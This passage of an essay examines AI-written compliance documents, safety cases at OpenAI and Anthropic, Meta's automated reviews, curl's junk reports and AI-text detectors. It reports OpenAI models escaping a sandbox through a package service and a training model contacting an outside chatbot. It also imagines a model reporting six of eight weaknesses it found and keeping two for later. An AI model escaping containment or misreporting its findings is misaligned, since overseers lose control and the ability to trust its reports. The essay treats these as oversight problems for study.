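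None of the 120 systems exists, so every statement that a company had tested or monitored something was false. The experts could still assess the excerpts much as they would assess a real file. A regulator who has only the file can't check whether its statements are true either. If the bank in the example had written 40 rejections a day instead of 400, the file would no longer have shown a violation, regardless of what the bank's employees were doing. Gemini's assessments agreed closely with the experts', but they too addressed only whether a system would comply if its description were true.

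The study had no real files to mix in, so it does not show whether experts can tell invented files from real ones. A complete file would also give a careful reader more chances to find contradictions than an excerpt about one article. But the model was modest even for 2025, and the researchers usually asked it to include flaws, which a company would not do. A company could also have a second model score each draft and keep revising until the score reached 5, a kind of gaming that Marino and colleagues warn about.

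Assessors can inspect source code and interview staff as well as read documents. But Marino and colleagues limited their test to technical documentation because assessors in earlier research had called it the most important factor in their judgements, and the team's own interviews supported this.

### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

Developers' reports on their most capable models depend less on legal description and more on experiments. OpenAI's framework describes how the company gets from an experiment to a decision. The framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

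One such risk is that a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's staff work out what help the novice would need, such as advice on why an experiment failed, and test the model on safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. A poor result helps to rule out the danger, but OpenAI treats any single test as showing only the minimum the model can do, because somebody may later get more out of it. If the model does well, OpenAI looks for further evidence, for example from experts who try to misuse the model, since the test alone doesn't prove the danger. It then considers the safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, it writes a justification for its decision, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

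OpenAI calls its judgement about whether a model has reached a danger threshold "holistic", meaning that it is not set by a formula. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal rules from 2025, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts contribute to the justification "as available and appropriate".

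The tests are a weak point in any such report. When a developer says that a model is safer than the last one, the developer means that the new model scored better on tests somebody built. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes this point about the company's own work and adds that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game. Tang (2026) notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders also cannot confirm that the model in the report is the one the company released, or that the published record of a test is complete.

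In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The companies were judging different models, so both may have been right. But someone reading their documents would struggle to tell whether the companies reached different decisions because their models differed or only because their judgement did.

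Anthropic has since let outsiders check more of this work. The research group SecureBio reviews the biosecurity chapter of the company's risk reports. METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic, will publish its own assessments.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models broke out of an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet. They got into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got out through an internal service that OpenAI used to fetch software packages. Someone describing the test environment in June could have written, in good faith, that it had no internet access.

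OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each more capable generation of models behaves in new ways.

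*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for training models safely. The safety case covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague outside the group that wrote the case then looks for weaknesses in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to verify the contents of the safety case. OpenAI should also have a plan to pause every run that depends on the case if somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

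Several of these steps address faults in the Nimrod safety case, whose independent adviser signed it off without reading the reports. The dissent report makes it somebody's job to read the case closely. The vetoes are less of a safeguard than they appear, because all three reviewers start from the same document, and if it leaves out the package service, they could all miss it. By comparison, if three reviewers worked independently and each had an even chance of spotting a flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5 per cent of the time.

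A dissent report also depends on staff feeling free to dissent. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, told the company's oversight bodies that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety case programme. This is one side of a dispute, but a company that wants honest objections from its staff has reason to care how they see the firings.

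OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers a model from research to use by staff and then by the public. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

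OpenAI also says in that document that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Somebody could time this, as they could the chlorine plant's ten minutes. But the 35 seconds begin when a person gives the order. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after about two and a half hours. A safety case that gave only the 35-second figure would leave out most of that delay.

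### When a model helps to assess itself

OpenAI has disclosed that it uses AI to produce some of the evidence about its models' safety. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment so that staff can fix the weaknesses the models find. AI agents also look for and fix training tasks on which a model could get a high score by cheating.

Using a capable model to look for ways out of an environment makes sense as engineering, because it can try thousands while a person tries a few. It also creates a conflict of interest if the model has aims that its developer did not intend. Suppose the model finds eight weaknesses, reports six and keeps two for later use. Its report would look just as thorough as one that listed all eight, and the developer may cite it as evidence that the environment is secure.

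OpenAI's own framework treats this ability as a danger. In the middle of its three tiers for loss of control, a model can find and exploit gaps in monitoring and insert subtle flaws that survive expert review. A developer therefore needs to know that it can trust a model before relying on the model's report, but that report is part of the evidence for trusting the model.

Staff could plant weaknesses and count how many the model reports, though a model that recognised the planted ones could report only those. A model from another developer would have less of a conflict of interest, but it might overlook the same weaknesses. The conflict also arises if the model only writes the text, because a summary of 300 test results can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the two results that mattered.

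### Is a safety case the right document?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for AI for their bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm the judgement of the people who use them. He thinks that developers should focus on collecting evidence. People whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for support and explain away whatever doesn't fit. The Nimrod's engineers, who assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, made this mistake. People who only collect evidence can report that it is mixed.

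Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply on behalf of safety engineering in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They share the worry about paper safety, but think Greenblatt's criticism applies to the kind of safety case that AI researchers have been proposing, in which a developer finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers instead identify hazards from the start, change the design to reduce them, and keep updating the case until the aircraft is retired. On this view, the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

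Feakins and colleagues also object to how AI researchers build the arguments. One published template claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence for this, with no argument connecting the two. If the evidence is that a model failed 50 hacking tasks, the developer still has to explain why those tasks resemble what an attacker would try, and a critic is most likely to find a defeater in that explanation. This is also a difficulty for Greenblatt's position, because somebody has to decide what the collected evidence means, and nobody else can check their reasoning unless they write it down.

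The Nimrod example partly supports both sides. The aircraft's safety case came from an industry with long experience of writing them, so established methods do not prevent paper safety. But BAE and the ministry wrote it after the fleet had been flying for some 30 years, an extreme example of the late, confirmatory safety case that Feakins and colleagues criticise. OpenAI's September guidelines are closer to what Feakins and colleagues want, because the safety case is due before training continues, when it can still change how the training is done.

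In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among York's safety engineers, doubts that the engineers' methods carry over so easily to AI. Long explains that the engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying the conditions in which it will operate. For a highly capable AI system, each step raises unsolved scientific questions. In the July breakout, for instance, a boundary drawn around the model and its test environment might have left out the package service. It is also hard to specify the conditions of use for a model that millions of people can ask to do almost anything.

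*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, makes a more political objection. Some people in the industry want a rule that a company may release a model only if it convinces outside auditors that the model is safe. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let the company continue, and they would probably approve dangerous models. Westover wants risk assessment to continue, but doesn't think permission to proceed should depend on it yet.

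How much the auditors' approval is worth depends on what they can do. If they can run their own tests and withhold approval until the company answers their doubts, even a weak argument may lead them to a real problem. Auditors who can only read what the company gives them are in much the same position as the officials who approved BP's spill plan. Westover would prefer limits that don't require anyone to judge an argument, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. Officials would still need the company's records to enforce such a ban, but only to check which models its researchers had used and when.

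## Is cheaper compliance a gain for regulation?

Opponents of a new rule usually object to its cost. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) collects some estimates of such costs. California expected initial compliance with its 2018 consumer privacy law to cost about $55 billion, and the economists Trebbi and Zhang estimated that an average American firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Automated compliance means using AI systems to do such tasks cheaply and with little human work. If AI did nine tenths of them for almost nothing, the average firm would save about 1.2 per cent of its labour costs, and governments could ask for more protection at the same cost.

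### The argument that compliance will be free

Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, takes this idea furthest. Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects compliance to become so cheap that legislators can stop worrying about its cost. The argument has five steps:

1. Most compliance work is legal work, such as interpreting rules, assessing risks and writing reports.
2. It is simpler and more routine than most of what lawyers do.
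3. AI can already do a lot of legal work and will soon do more.
4. AI will therefore push the cost of compliance work close to zero.
5. The cost of compliance will then no longer be a good reason to oppose a rule.

The evidence for the second step is thin. American law schools teach compliance in one-year degrees, while a full law degree takes three, but the shorter course may only mean that the job needs less law and more technical knowledge, such as how valves work. The third step looks stronger now than in 2025, when Ohm relied partly on experiments in which law students worked faster, and mostly better, with AI. Since then, an AI tool has produced 208 pages of a reactor licence application in a day.

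For the fourth step, Ohm reviewed the duties in the EU's AI Act, such as describing a system's design and writing instructions for its users, and concluded that AI could do every one of them "partially or entirely". Partial automation could still leave people with much of the work. If AI does half of a 100-hour task, 50 hours remain. Ohm also accepts that AI cannot fully replace people where a rule requires a board to scrutinise a decision or a company to consult the public.

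A German copyright case better shows what cheaper compliance could make possible. German law lets people collect images from the web for data mining, but for most purposes an owner can opt out in a "machine readable" way. Some owners had opted out only in ordinary prose, in their websites' terms of service. A court in Hamburg reasoned that this could count, because language models can now find and interpret such terms. The dataset in the case listed billions of images, and nobody could have hired enough people to read the terms behind them. AI may therefore let lawmakers impose useful duties that used to be impractical, which is probably the best reason to welcome cheaper compliance.

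Ohm answers the objection that AI is too unreliable for compliance work by arguing that unreliable AI would itself need stricter regulation. This is a fair answer about regulating AI companies, but it doesn't help a chemical safety regulator who has to read unreliable AI-written plans.

### What counts as paperwork?

The argument also depends on separating the burden of compliance from the change a rule is meant to cause. If a city bans facial recognition, the police have to dismantle their systems and investigate crimes in other ways. Ohm does not count this as compliance burden, because it is the purpose of the ban. Ohm's definition covers only the office work that accompanies such changes, including due diligence and tasks that need judgement.

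This works for a ban, but some rules change what people do by making them do the office work. Suppose the manager of the chlorine plant spends 40 hours on her emergency plan, 25 of them writing and 15 walking the site and timing the night crew. If AI cuts the writing to 2 hours, the plan takes 17 hours and the town is as safe as before. If she also skips the walk and the timing and uses AI-generated guesses instead, the plan takes 2 hours. This saves more time but omits the part of the work that protected the town.

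The Massachusetts planning law is the hardest case for Ohm, because any benefit came from what managers noticed while planning. If a firm had AI write its plan and nobody looked at the factory, the firm would comply at almost no cost, and the law would achieve almost nothing. Ohm could reply that the definition already excludes any change in behaviour that a law encourages. That reply is consistent, but it means a legislator can't treat all 40 of the manager's hours as waste and first has to find out which of them made a difference.

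If AI did some of the analysis too, such as working out where a factory's missing solvent went, the law could still work, as long as someone who could put lids on the tanks read the finding and acted on it.

### A rule that waits until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain than Ohm does. For example, AI can't shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a developer releases a model, or physically guard a data centre. They also note that compliance is not yet cheap, so legislators still have to decide whether to regulate AI now or later. The two generally disagree about that but suggest a compromise. A legislature could pass a rule today that takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply, a mechanism they call an "automatability trigger".

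Their example is a ban on exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover a model that was trained with more than $10 million of computing power and that substantially helps a person without advanced training engineer a pathogen, such as by halving the cost. Experts now do much of the testing for such help by hand, which a small developer might not be able to afford.

The ban would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to:

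- wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless models and miss no more than 1 per cent of dangerous ones;
- cost no more than $10,000 per model;
- be available to every affected firm on fair terms;
- produce a summary that a person could easily check.

The numbers are placeholders, but any strict limit on errors would be hard to verify. A test that misses 1 per cent of dangerous models has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 299 in a row. So the Secretary would need to see a test catch all of roughly 300 models already known to be dangerous to be reasonably confident that it met the standard. False alarms would matter too. If 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, a test that misses 1 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would flag about 10 dangerous models and 10 harmless ones.

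The Secretary could also put off the decision indefinitely. In Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier admit that nothing in their draft requires the Secretary to decide, so an administration opposed to regulation could delay the rule for a long time. They say legislators could add a provision to prevent this.

Even a willing Secretary might act too late if a dangerous model arrived before a cheap test. O'Keefe and Frazier think the model and the test should arrive at roughly the same time, at least for risks that grow with general ability, because an AI that can automate compliance must already be quite advanced. I expect the test to come later, though, because a model may be able to help make a pathogen well before anyone can show that a test for this ability is 99 per cent accurate.

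In this example, the software would test the model itself, so cheaper compliance would still produce evidence about the danger. A trigger based on the price of writing documents would be much worse, because a planning law would take effect just when firms could satisfy it without planning.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that regulators might inspect firms less often if the firms properly use approved compliance software. This could make sense if the software tests a firm's systems directly. If it mostly drafts documents, officials would inspect firms less just as the documents became weaker evidence of compliance. Firms that gave the software misleading information would no longer qualify for fewer inspections, but officials might need an inspection to catch them.

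### Meta's product reviews

Ohm cites Meta's plan to automate reviews as a sign that companies are starting to automate compliance. But those reviews were also supposed to influence Meta's products.

In 2019 the US government accused the company, then called Facebook, of breaking an earlier privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The company settled for $5 billion and accepted new duties. Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), it must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and record its decision. If the risk is material, the company must also list known safeguards it chose not to use and explain why. An outside assessor examines the whole programme every two years and may not rely primarily on managers' assertions. The rules for these reviews do not require a person to carry them out, and the company must take account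 of more efficient ways to control risk.

Allyn and Bond (May 2025) reported from internal documents, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. These covered privacy and other dangers, such as harm to children. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the new process, human review would no longer be the default. The product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what to do about them, and then verify that it had met these requirements.

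Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, would keep human experts for new and complex ones, and was auditing the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, saw room for some automation but thought too much would make the reviews worse. Most engineers are not privacy experts, and Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks.

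Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) went further in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. They argued that AI can only repeat patterns, so it can't identify new risks and would approve whatever Meta used to approve. The claim about new risks is too strong, since models have given safety engineers useful suggestions about hazards, even if they often missed rare ones. They also objected that Meta was removing employees who might have pushed it to reduce a risk or abandon a product. That objection is harder to answer, because getting a company to do those things is the point of an assessment.

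In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 people from its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Meta said in a memo that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable. Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) that Meta would not disclose how many people still worked on privacy compliance. US senators accused Meta of cutting staff who worked on the reviews the FTC had ordered, according to PYMNTS. EPIC published a letter urging the FTC to enforce the order.

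*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) gave Meta's own account the following March. Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. According to Protti, AI now fills in key documents, usually does the first pass and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code, and experts check its work. Protti claimed much better results but gave no figures for the risks the reviews catch or miss.

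Checking the code improves on a questionnaire because it does not depend on how the engineer describes the product. Having AI fill in the documents could weaken oversight, because an engineer who once had to explain how a feature used people's data may now only confirm an explanation that AI has written.

Meta's audits of automated decisions could show whether the system works, but only if they are large or well targeted. Suppose software approves 27,000 products a year and 27 of them have a serious flaw. If experts recheck a random 1 per cent of the approvals, their sample has only about a 24 per cent chance of including any of the flawed products. They would probably learn more by concentrating on products that are for children or use health data.

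The closest later evidence comes from a different job, deciding which posts to remove. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported that employees had called Meta's shift to AI moderation "a mess". Meta replied that in its latest tests AI made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people when removing posts and found 10 per cent more violations. A user can appeal if AI wrongly removes her post, but when AI wrongly approves a product, there may be no complaint until the product has harmed someone.

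It is also unclear who would decide whether automated reviews satisfy the settlement. Meta has told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

### Who gains, and what could cancel the gain

Small firms should benefit most, because the cost of a document often depends little on the size of the firm. A filing that costs $200,000 to prepare would take 10 per cent of annual revenue at a firm that earns $2 million and 0.01 per cent at one that earns $2 billion. If AI reduced the cost to $20,000, those shares would fall to 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent. Ohm expects cheap AI consultancies to bring such savings to start-ups.

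The quality of these services may vary. Bloomberg Government noted that firms with smaller budgets may not get AI as good as Meta's, and quoted a lawyer who expects the firm that uses the tool to remain legally responsible. If the accusations against Delve are true, customers who paid it for quick and easy compliance received false evidence.

People without lawyers gain too. A woman who is entitled to a benefit may lose it because she doesn't know which rule to cite. If a chatbot tells her, the benefits office loses no useful information, because her knowledge of the rules didn't affect whether she qualified. Regulators could also get better data. O'Keefe and Frazier note in Lawfare that firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated information, and an AI agent could correct a plant's emergency contact list whenever someone on it left.

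Longer rules could cancel much of this gain. Ohm warns that legislators may write laws too complex for people to understand once AI can handle the complexity. If AI cuts the cost of each page by 90 per cent and an agency asks for ten times as many pages, firms pay as much as before and the agency has ten times as much to read. Ohm wants legislators to resist writing such laws, but telling them compliance is free removes one of their main reasons to keep rules short. Companies that send security questionnaires to their suppliers would also have less reason to keep the questionnaires short.

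### Which documents can safely become cheap?

Both sides can be right, because the effect depends on what a document is for and who still does the work behind it.

| Document | Cheaper writing helps if | It does harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The office decides on facts it can check, such as income | Reviewers choose winners largely by the quality of the text |
| Routine filing | The figures come from real records and somebody checks a sample | AI fills gaps with plausible estimates |
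| Plan or risk assessment | Somebody with the power to change the site or product studies the risks | The law relied on the writing to make people think |
| Safety case | Engineers still search for hazards themselves | The draft replaces their search |
| Audit report | The auditor chooses her own sample and tests it | The conclusions come from a template |
| Attestation | The signer has checked the facts | The signer approves more statements than she can check |

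A single document can need both treatments. The chlorine plant's emergency plan contains a telephone list, which AI can keep up to date, and a shutdown time, which somebody has to measure. A legislator could let the manager use AI to write the whole plan but require her to record when she timed the night crew's shutdown, who took part and how long it took.

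## Can fees, caps, detectors or AI reviewers restore the filter?

An overseer who receives too many documents, or no longer trusts them, can charge for filing, limit how much each person sends, reject AI-written text, or have AI read everything. Fees and caps can reduce the number of documents. It is harder to say whether any of these measures can separate careful filers from careless ones, but the worked example of safety reports helps answer that question for fees.

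### What a fee sorts by

In that example, AI cut the cost of a good report to 2 for a diligent firm and 6 for a careless one, and approval was worth 50 to each. If the regulator charges a fee of 45, the diligent firm still gains 3 by filing and the careless firm loses 1, so only the diligent firm files. But if the fee is below 44 both firms file, and if it is above 48 neither does. The regulator doesn't know the firms' costs or what approval is worth to them, so it can't tell where to set the fee.

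Firms also differ in how much approval is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 30 to a small diligent firm and 500 to a large careless one. The fee of 45 excludes the small firm but not the large one. Similarly, a $20 fee for public complaints is more likely to deter a tenant living on benefits than a landlord's lawyer, even though the tenant's complaint may be the more serious. An office can waive the fee for people on low incomes, but they then have to fill in another form to prove their income.

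A refundable deposit works better in theory. Suppose the office takes a $50 deposit with each complaint and returns it if the complaint proves justified. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of being right expects to lose $5, and someone with a 5 per cent chance expects to lose $47.50. The deposit costs careless people more, as a costly signal should. It still excludes anyone who can't spare $50 for a few months, and somebody has to investigate each complaint to decide whether to return the money. Neither a fee nor a deposit would deter the chlorine plant from filing a bad plan, because the law requires it to file a plan.

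Caps depend on knowing who is submitting. NIH can limit each researcher to six applications a year because it knows who they are. A website that accepts reports from anonymous accounts can't easily tell one person with five accounts from five people. An institution can also stop accepting submissions altogether. According to *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld did this in 2023 because it was receiving so many stories written by AI. It later reopened, saying that it could separate human stories from AI ones well enough.

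### How curl ended its bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. A small team maintains it, and outsiders who find a security flaw report it to them. The project used to pay for confirmed flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. A bounty rewards people for looking, but it can also reward guessing. If a flaw pays $500 (an invented figure) and a careless report has a 2 per cent chance of success, the report is worth $10 to its sender. Nobody would spend a day writing it for that, but with AI it might take five minutes.

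The flow of junk reports to the curl project became intense during 2025. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, analyzed one in the slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The function described as faulty did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the sender's record of examining the crash was invented.

Stenberg first tried several milder measures, according to LWN, a news site about free software. A form asked people whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People who were banned could return the next day under new names. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, the platform where it had received reports.

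Two weeks later the number of reports had fallen, though Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 12 February that some junk was still arriving. The project returned to HackerOne in March, without a bounty. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the junk had almost gone, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. About 15 or 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the wave of AI reports.

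Ending the bounty probably explains only part of the improvement. When someone on social media asked what the project had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better AI tools had started finding real flaws, and people were reporting those flaws without being paid. curl's experience therefore can't show how much junk a bounty would attract today.

Better documents can be a bigger burden than bad ones. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that does not exist, but a typical report takes hours to days of work, and better ones take longer, according to Stenberg's slides. About ten reports arrived every day in one week of October 2026, according to his letter of 24 October. If each took four hours, that would be full-time work for five people.

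In response, Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that from 26 October people should report all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone could help assess them. Attackers can then read about those flaws before the team has fixed them, but the project accepted that risk because its maintainers were close to exhaustion. The project also now limits each contributor to two open proposed code changes at a time.

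A fee might have spared the maintainers some of this, but it would also have kept out reports of real flaws. Suppose the project used to receive 100 reports and now receives 200, of which 15 per cent are real. A fee that cut the number back to 100 without raising the share that are real would leave 15 real flaws unreported. Criminals could find many of them with the same tools.

### Asking people whether they used AI

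Disclosure rules depend on honesty from the people who have the most reason to lie. They also mostly target AI use rather than carelessness, and a careful firm may use AI while a careless one may not. Stenberg wrote in *“ignore the slop”* (2026) that curl had received hundreds of reports over the previous few months, and that they were typically accurate even though AI had played some part in every one. A rule against AI text would have excluded all of them.

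In 2026, NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, combined a disclosure rule with a detector for its position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors had to write the text substantially themselves and state how they had used AI. The organisers ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that they rejected 178 and asked for proof that another 123 complied with the rule. For 22 of the rejected papers, the detector had flagged at least half of the text and the authors had either denied using AI or not answered.

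To guard against false accusations, the organisers ran the detector on 159 papers from another conference in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and it scored none of them highly. They also checked that it ignored the kinds of editing the rule allowed, but on only ten short passages. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that a similar rule for peer reviews can't yet be enforced.

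To prove their case, authors had to supply a document history showing that the substance existed before they used AI and that a person had checked the result. Such a history is closer to evidence of diligence than a detector's score is, but an AI agent could fabricate the earlier drafts from a finished paper.

NeurIPS admitted that responsible users of AI often look the same as irresponsible ones, and chose to make authors bear the consequences of that uncertainty. A conference can do this because the worst outcome is a lost paper. If a safety regulator rejects a plan for its style, a hazard such as a chlorine tank at the edge of a town remains, without an accepted plan for managing it.

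### How accurate are the detectors?

The best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on passages of about 500 words. Bloggers, short-story writers and scientists wrote the human passages before 2022. Three recent AI models wrote the rest on similar subjects, once from a short instruction and once imitating a particular author's style after reading five of that author's passages.

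| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed, short instruction | AI text missed, imitated style | Same, scientific writing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 18% | 29% |

So detectors catch a lazy filer, but one who gives the model a few of the firm's old reports to imitate has a fair chance of escaping. Of the three kinds of writing, scientific writing is probably the closest to a safety report, though Epoch AI did not test any regulatory documents. Some companies also sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade detection, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that these companies offer guarantees.

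Results depend heavily on the detector and its settings. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78 per cent of human text. They suggest that an institution first decide what rate of false accusations it can tolerate, then look for a detector that stays below it. Only Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from before AI text was common, but it missed about 29 per cent of AI text in languages other than English.

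Institutions can lose this accuracy by treating every doubtful verdict as proof of AI use. GPTZero, for instance, can label a text as mixed or report low confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting all such verdicts as AI use raised GPTZero's rate of false accusations about tenfold. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles and found that the two detectors disagreed on 118.

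### A thousand filings

If 1,000 firms wrote their own safety plans, Originality.ai would wrongly flag about 38 of them as AI-written, at the error rate Epoch AI measured. Pangram and GPTZero might flag none, but finding no errors in 495 test passages is still consistent with a true error rate of about 0.6 per cent, or six firms in 1,000.

These errors are the smaller problem. Suppose instead that 800 of the firms did the work behind their plans and 200 did not, and that AI wrote the text for half of the diligent firms and nine tenths of the careless ones.

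| | AI wrote the plan | People wrote the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent firms | 400 | 400 |
| Careless firms | 180 | 20 |

A perfect detector flags 580 plans, and 400 of them come from diligent firms. If the regulator treats a flag as a sign of carelessness, it is wrong more than two thirds of the time. A detector with Originality.ai's error rate would also flag about 15 diligent firms that wrote their own plans, which is a small addition to the 400. A flag is still slightly informative, since 31 per cent of flagged firms are careless, compared with 20 per cent of all firms. But that difference shrinks as more diligent firms use AI, and disappears once every firm does.

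Detectors are more useful when the rule is about who wrote the text. For example, an office that asks for a witness's own account has reason to care whether a machine wrote it. Researchers can also use detectors to estimate how AI use is changing across thousands of documents, where a few errors matter much less than in an accusation against a single firm.

### AI reviewers at the FDA and the NRC

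AI can read as fast as it writes, so an overseer using AI could in principle keep up with any number of filings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has good reason to want this help, because it had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

In June 2025 the FDA gave its employees an AI assistant called Elsa for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and choosing sites to inspect. That July, some employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. Models have improved since then, but there seems to be no public measurement of whether reviewers who use such tools miss problems more or less often than reviewers who don't. By July 2026, turnover among the agency's leaders had made it unclear how quickly its wider AI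 plans would proceed, as Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*.

Published work on AI at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly concerns what AI might do, such as handling the routine exchanges with developers that Dave examined. The Department of Energy's projection that AI could halve review time still seems untested.

### How well AI judges

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested AI as a reviewer of safety cases and similar documents. They turned established review criteria into explicit rules and had four models apply them to cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some weaknesses, but they also invented some and made comments too general to be useful, and the team concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. The scores measured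 how coherent, useful and informative the comments were, so a review could score well and still miss a hazard that later causes an accident.

All four models are now old, but a newer test, of research proposals instead of safety cases, suggests that judgement is still a problem for better models. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed clearly and the researchers felt confident.

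The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the experts preferred in 60 per cent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the experts' choices about 77 per cent of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times in 20, so Fable 5 was only just better than chance. The team could not confidently distinguish any other model from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

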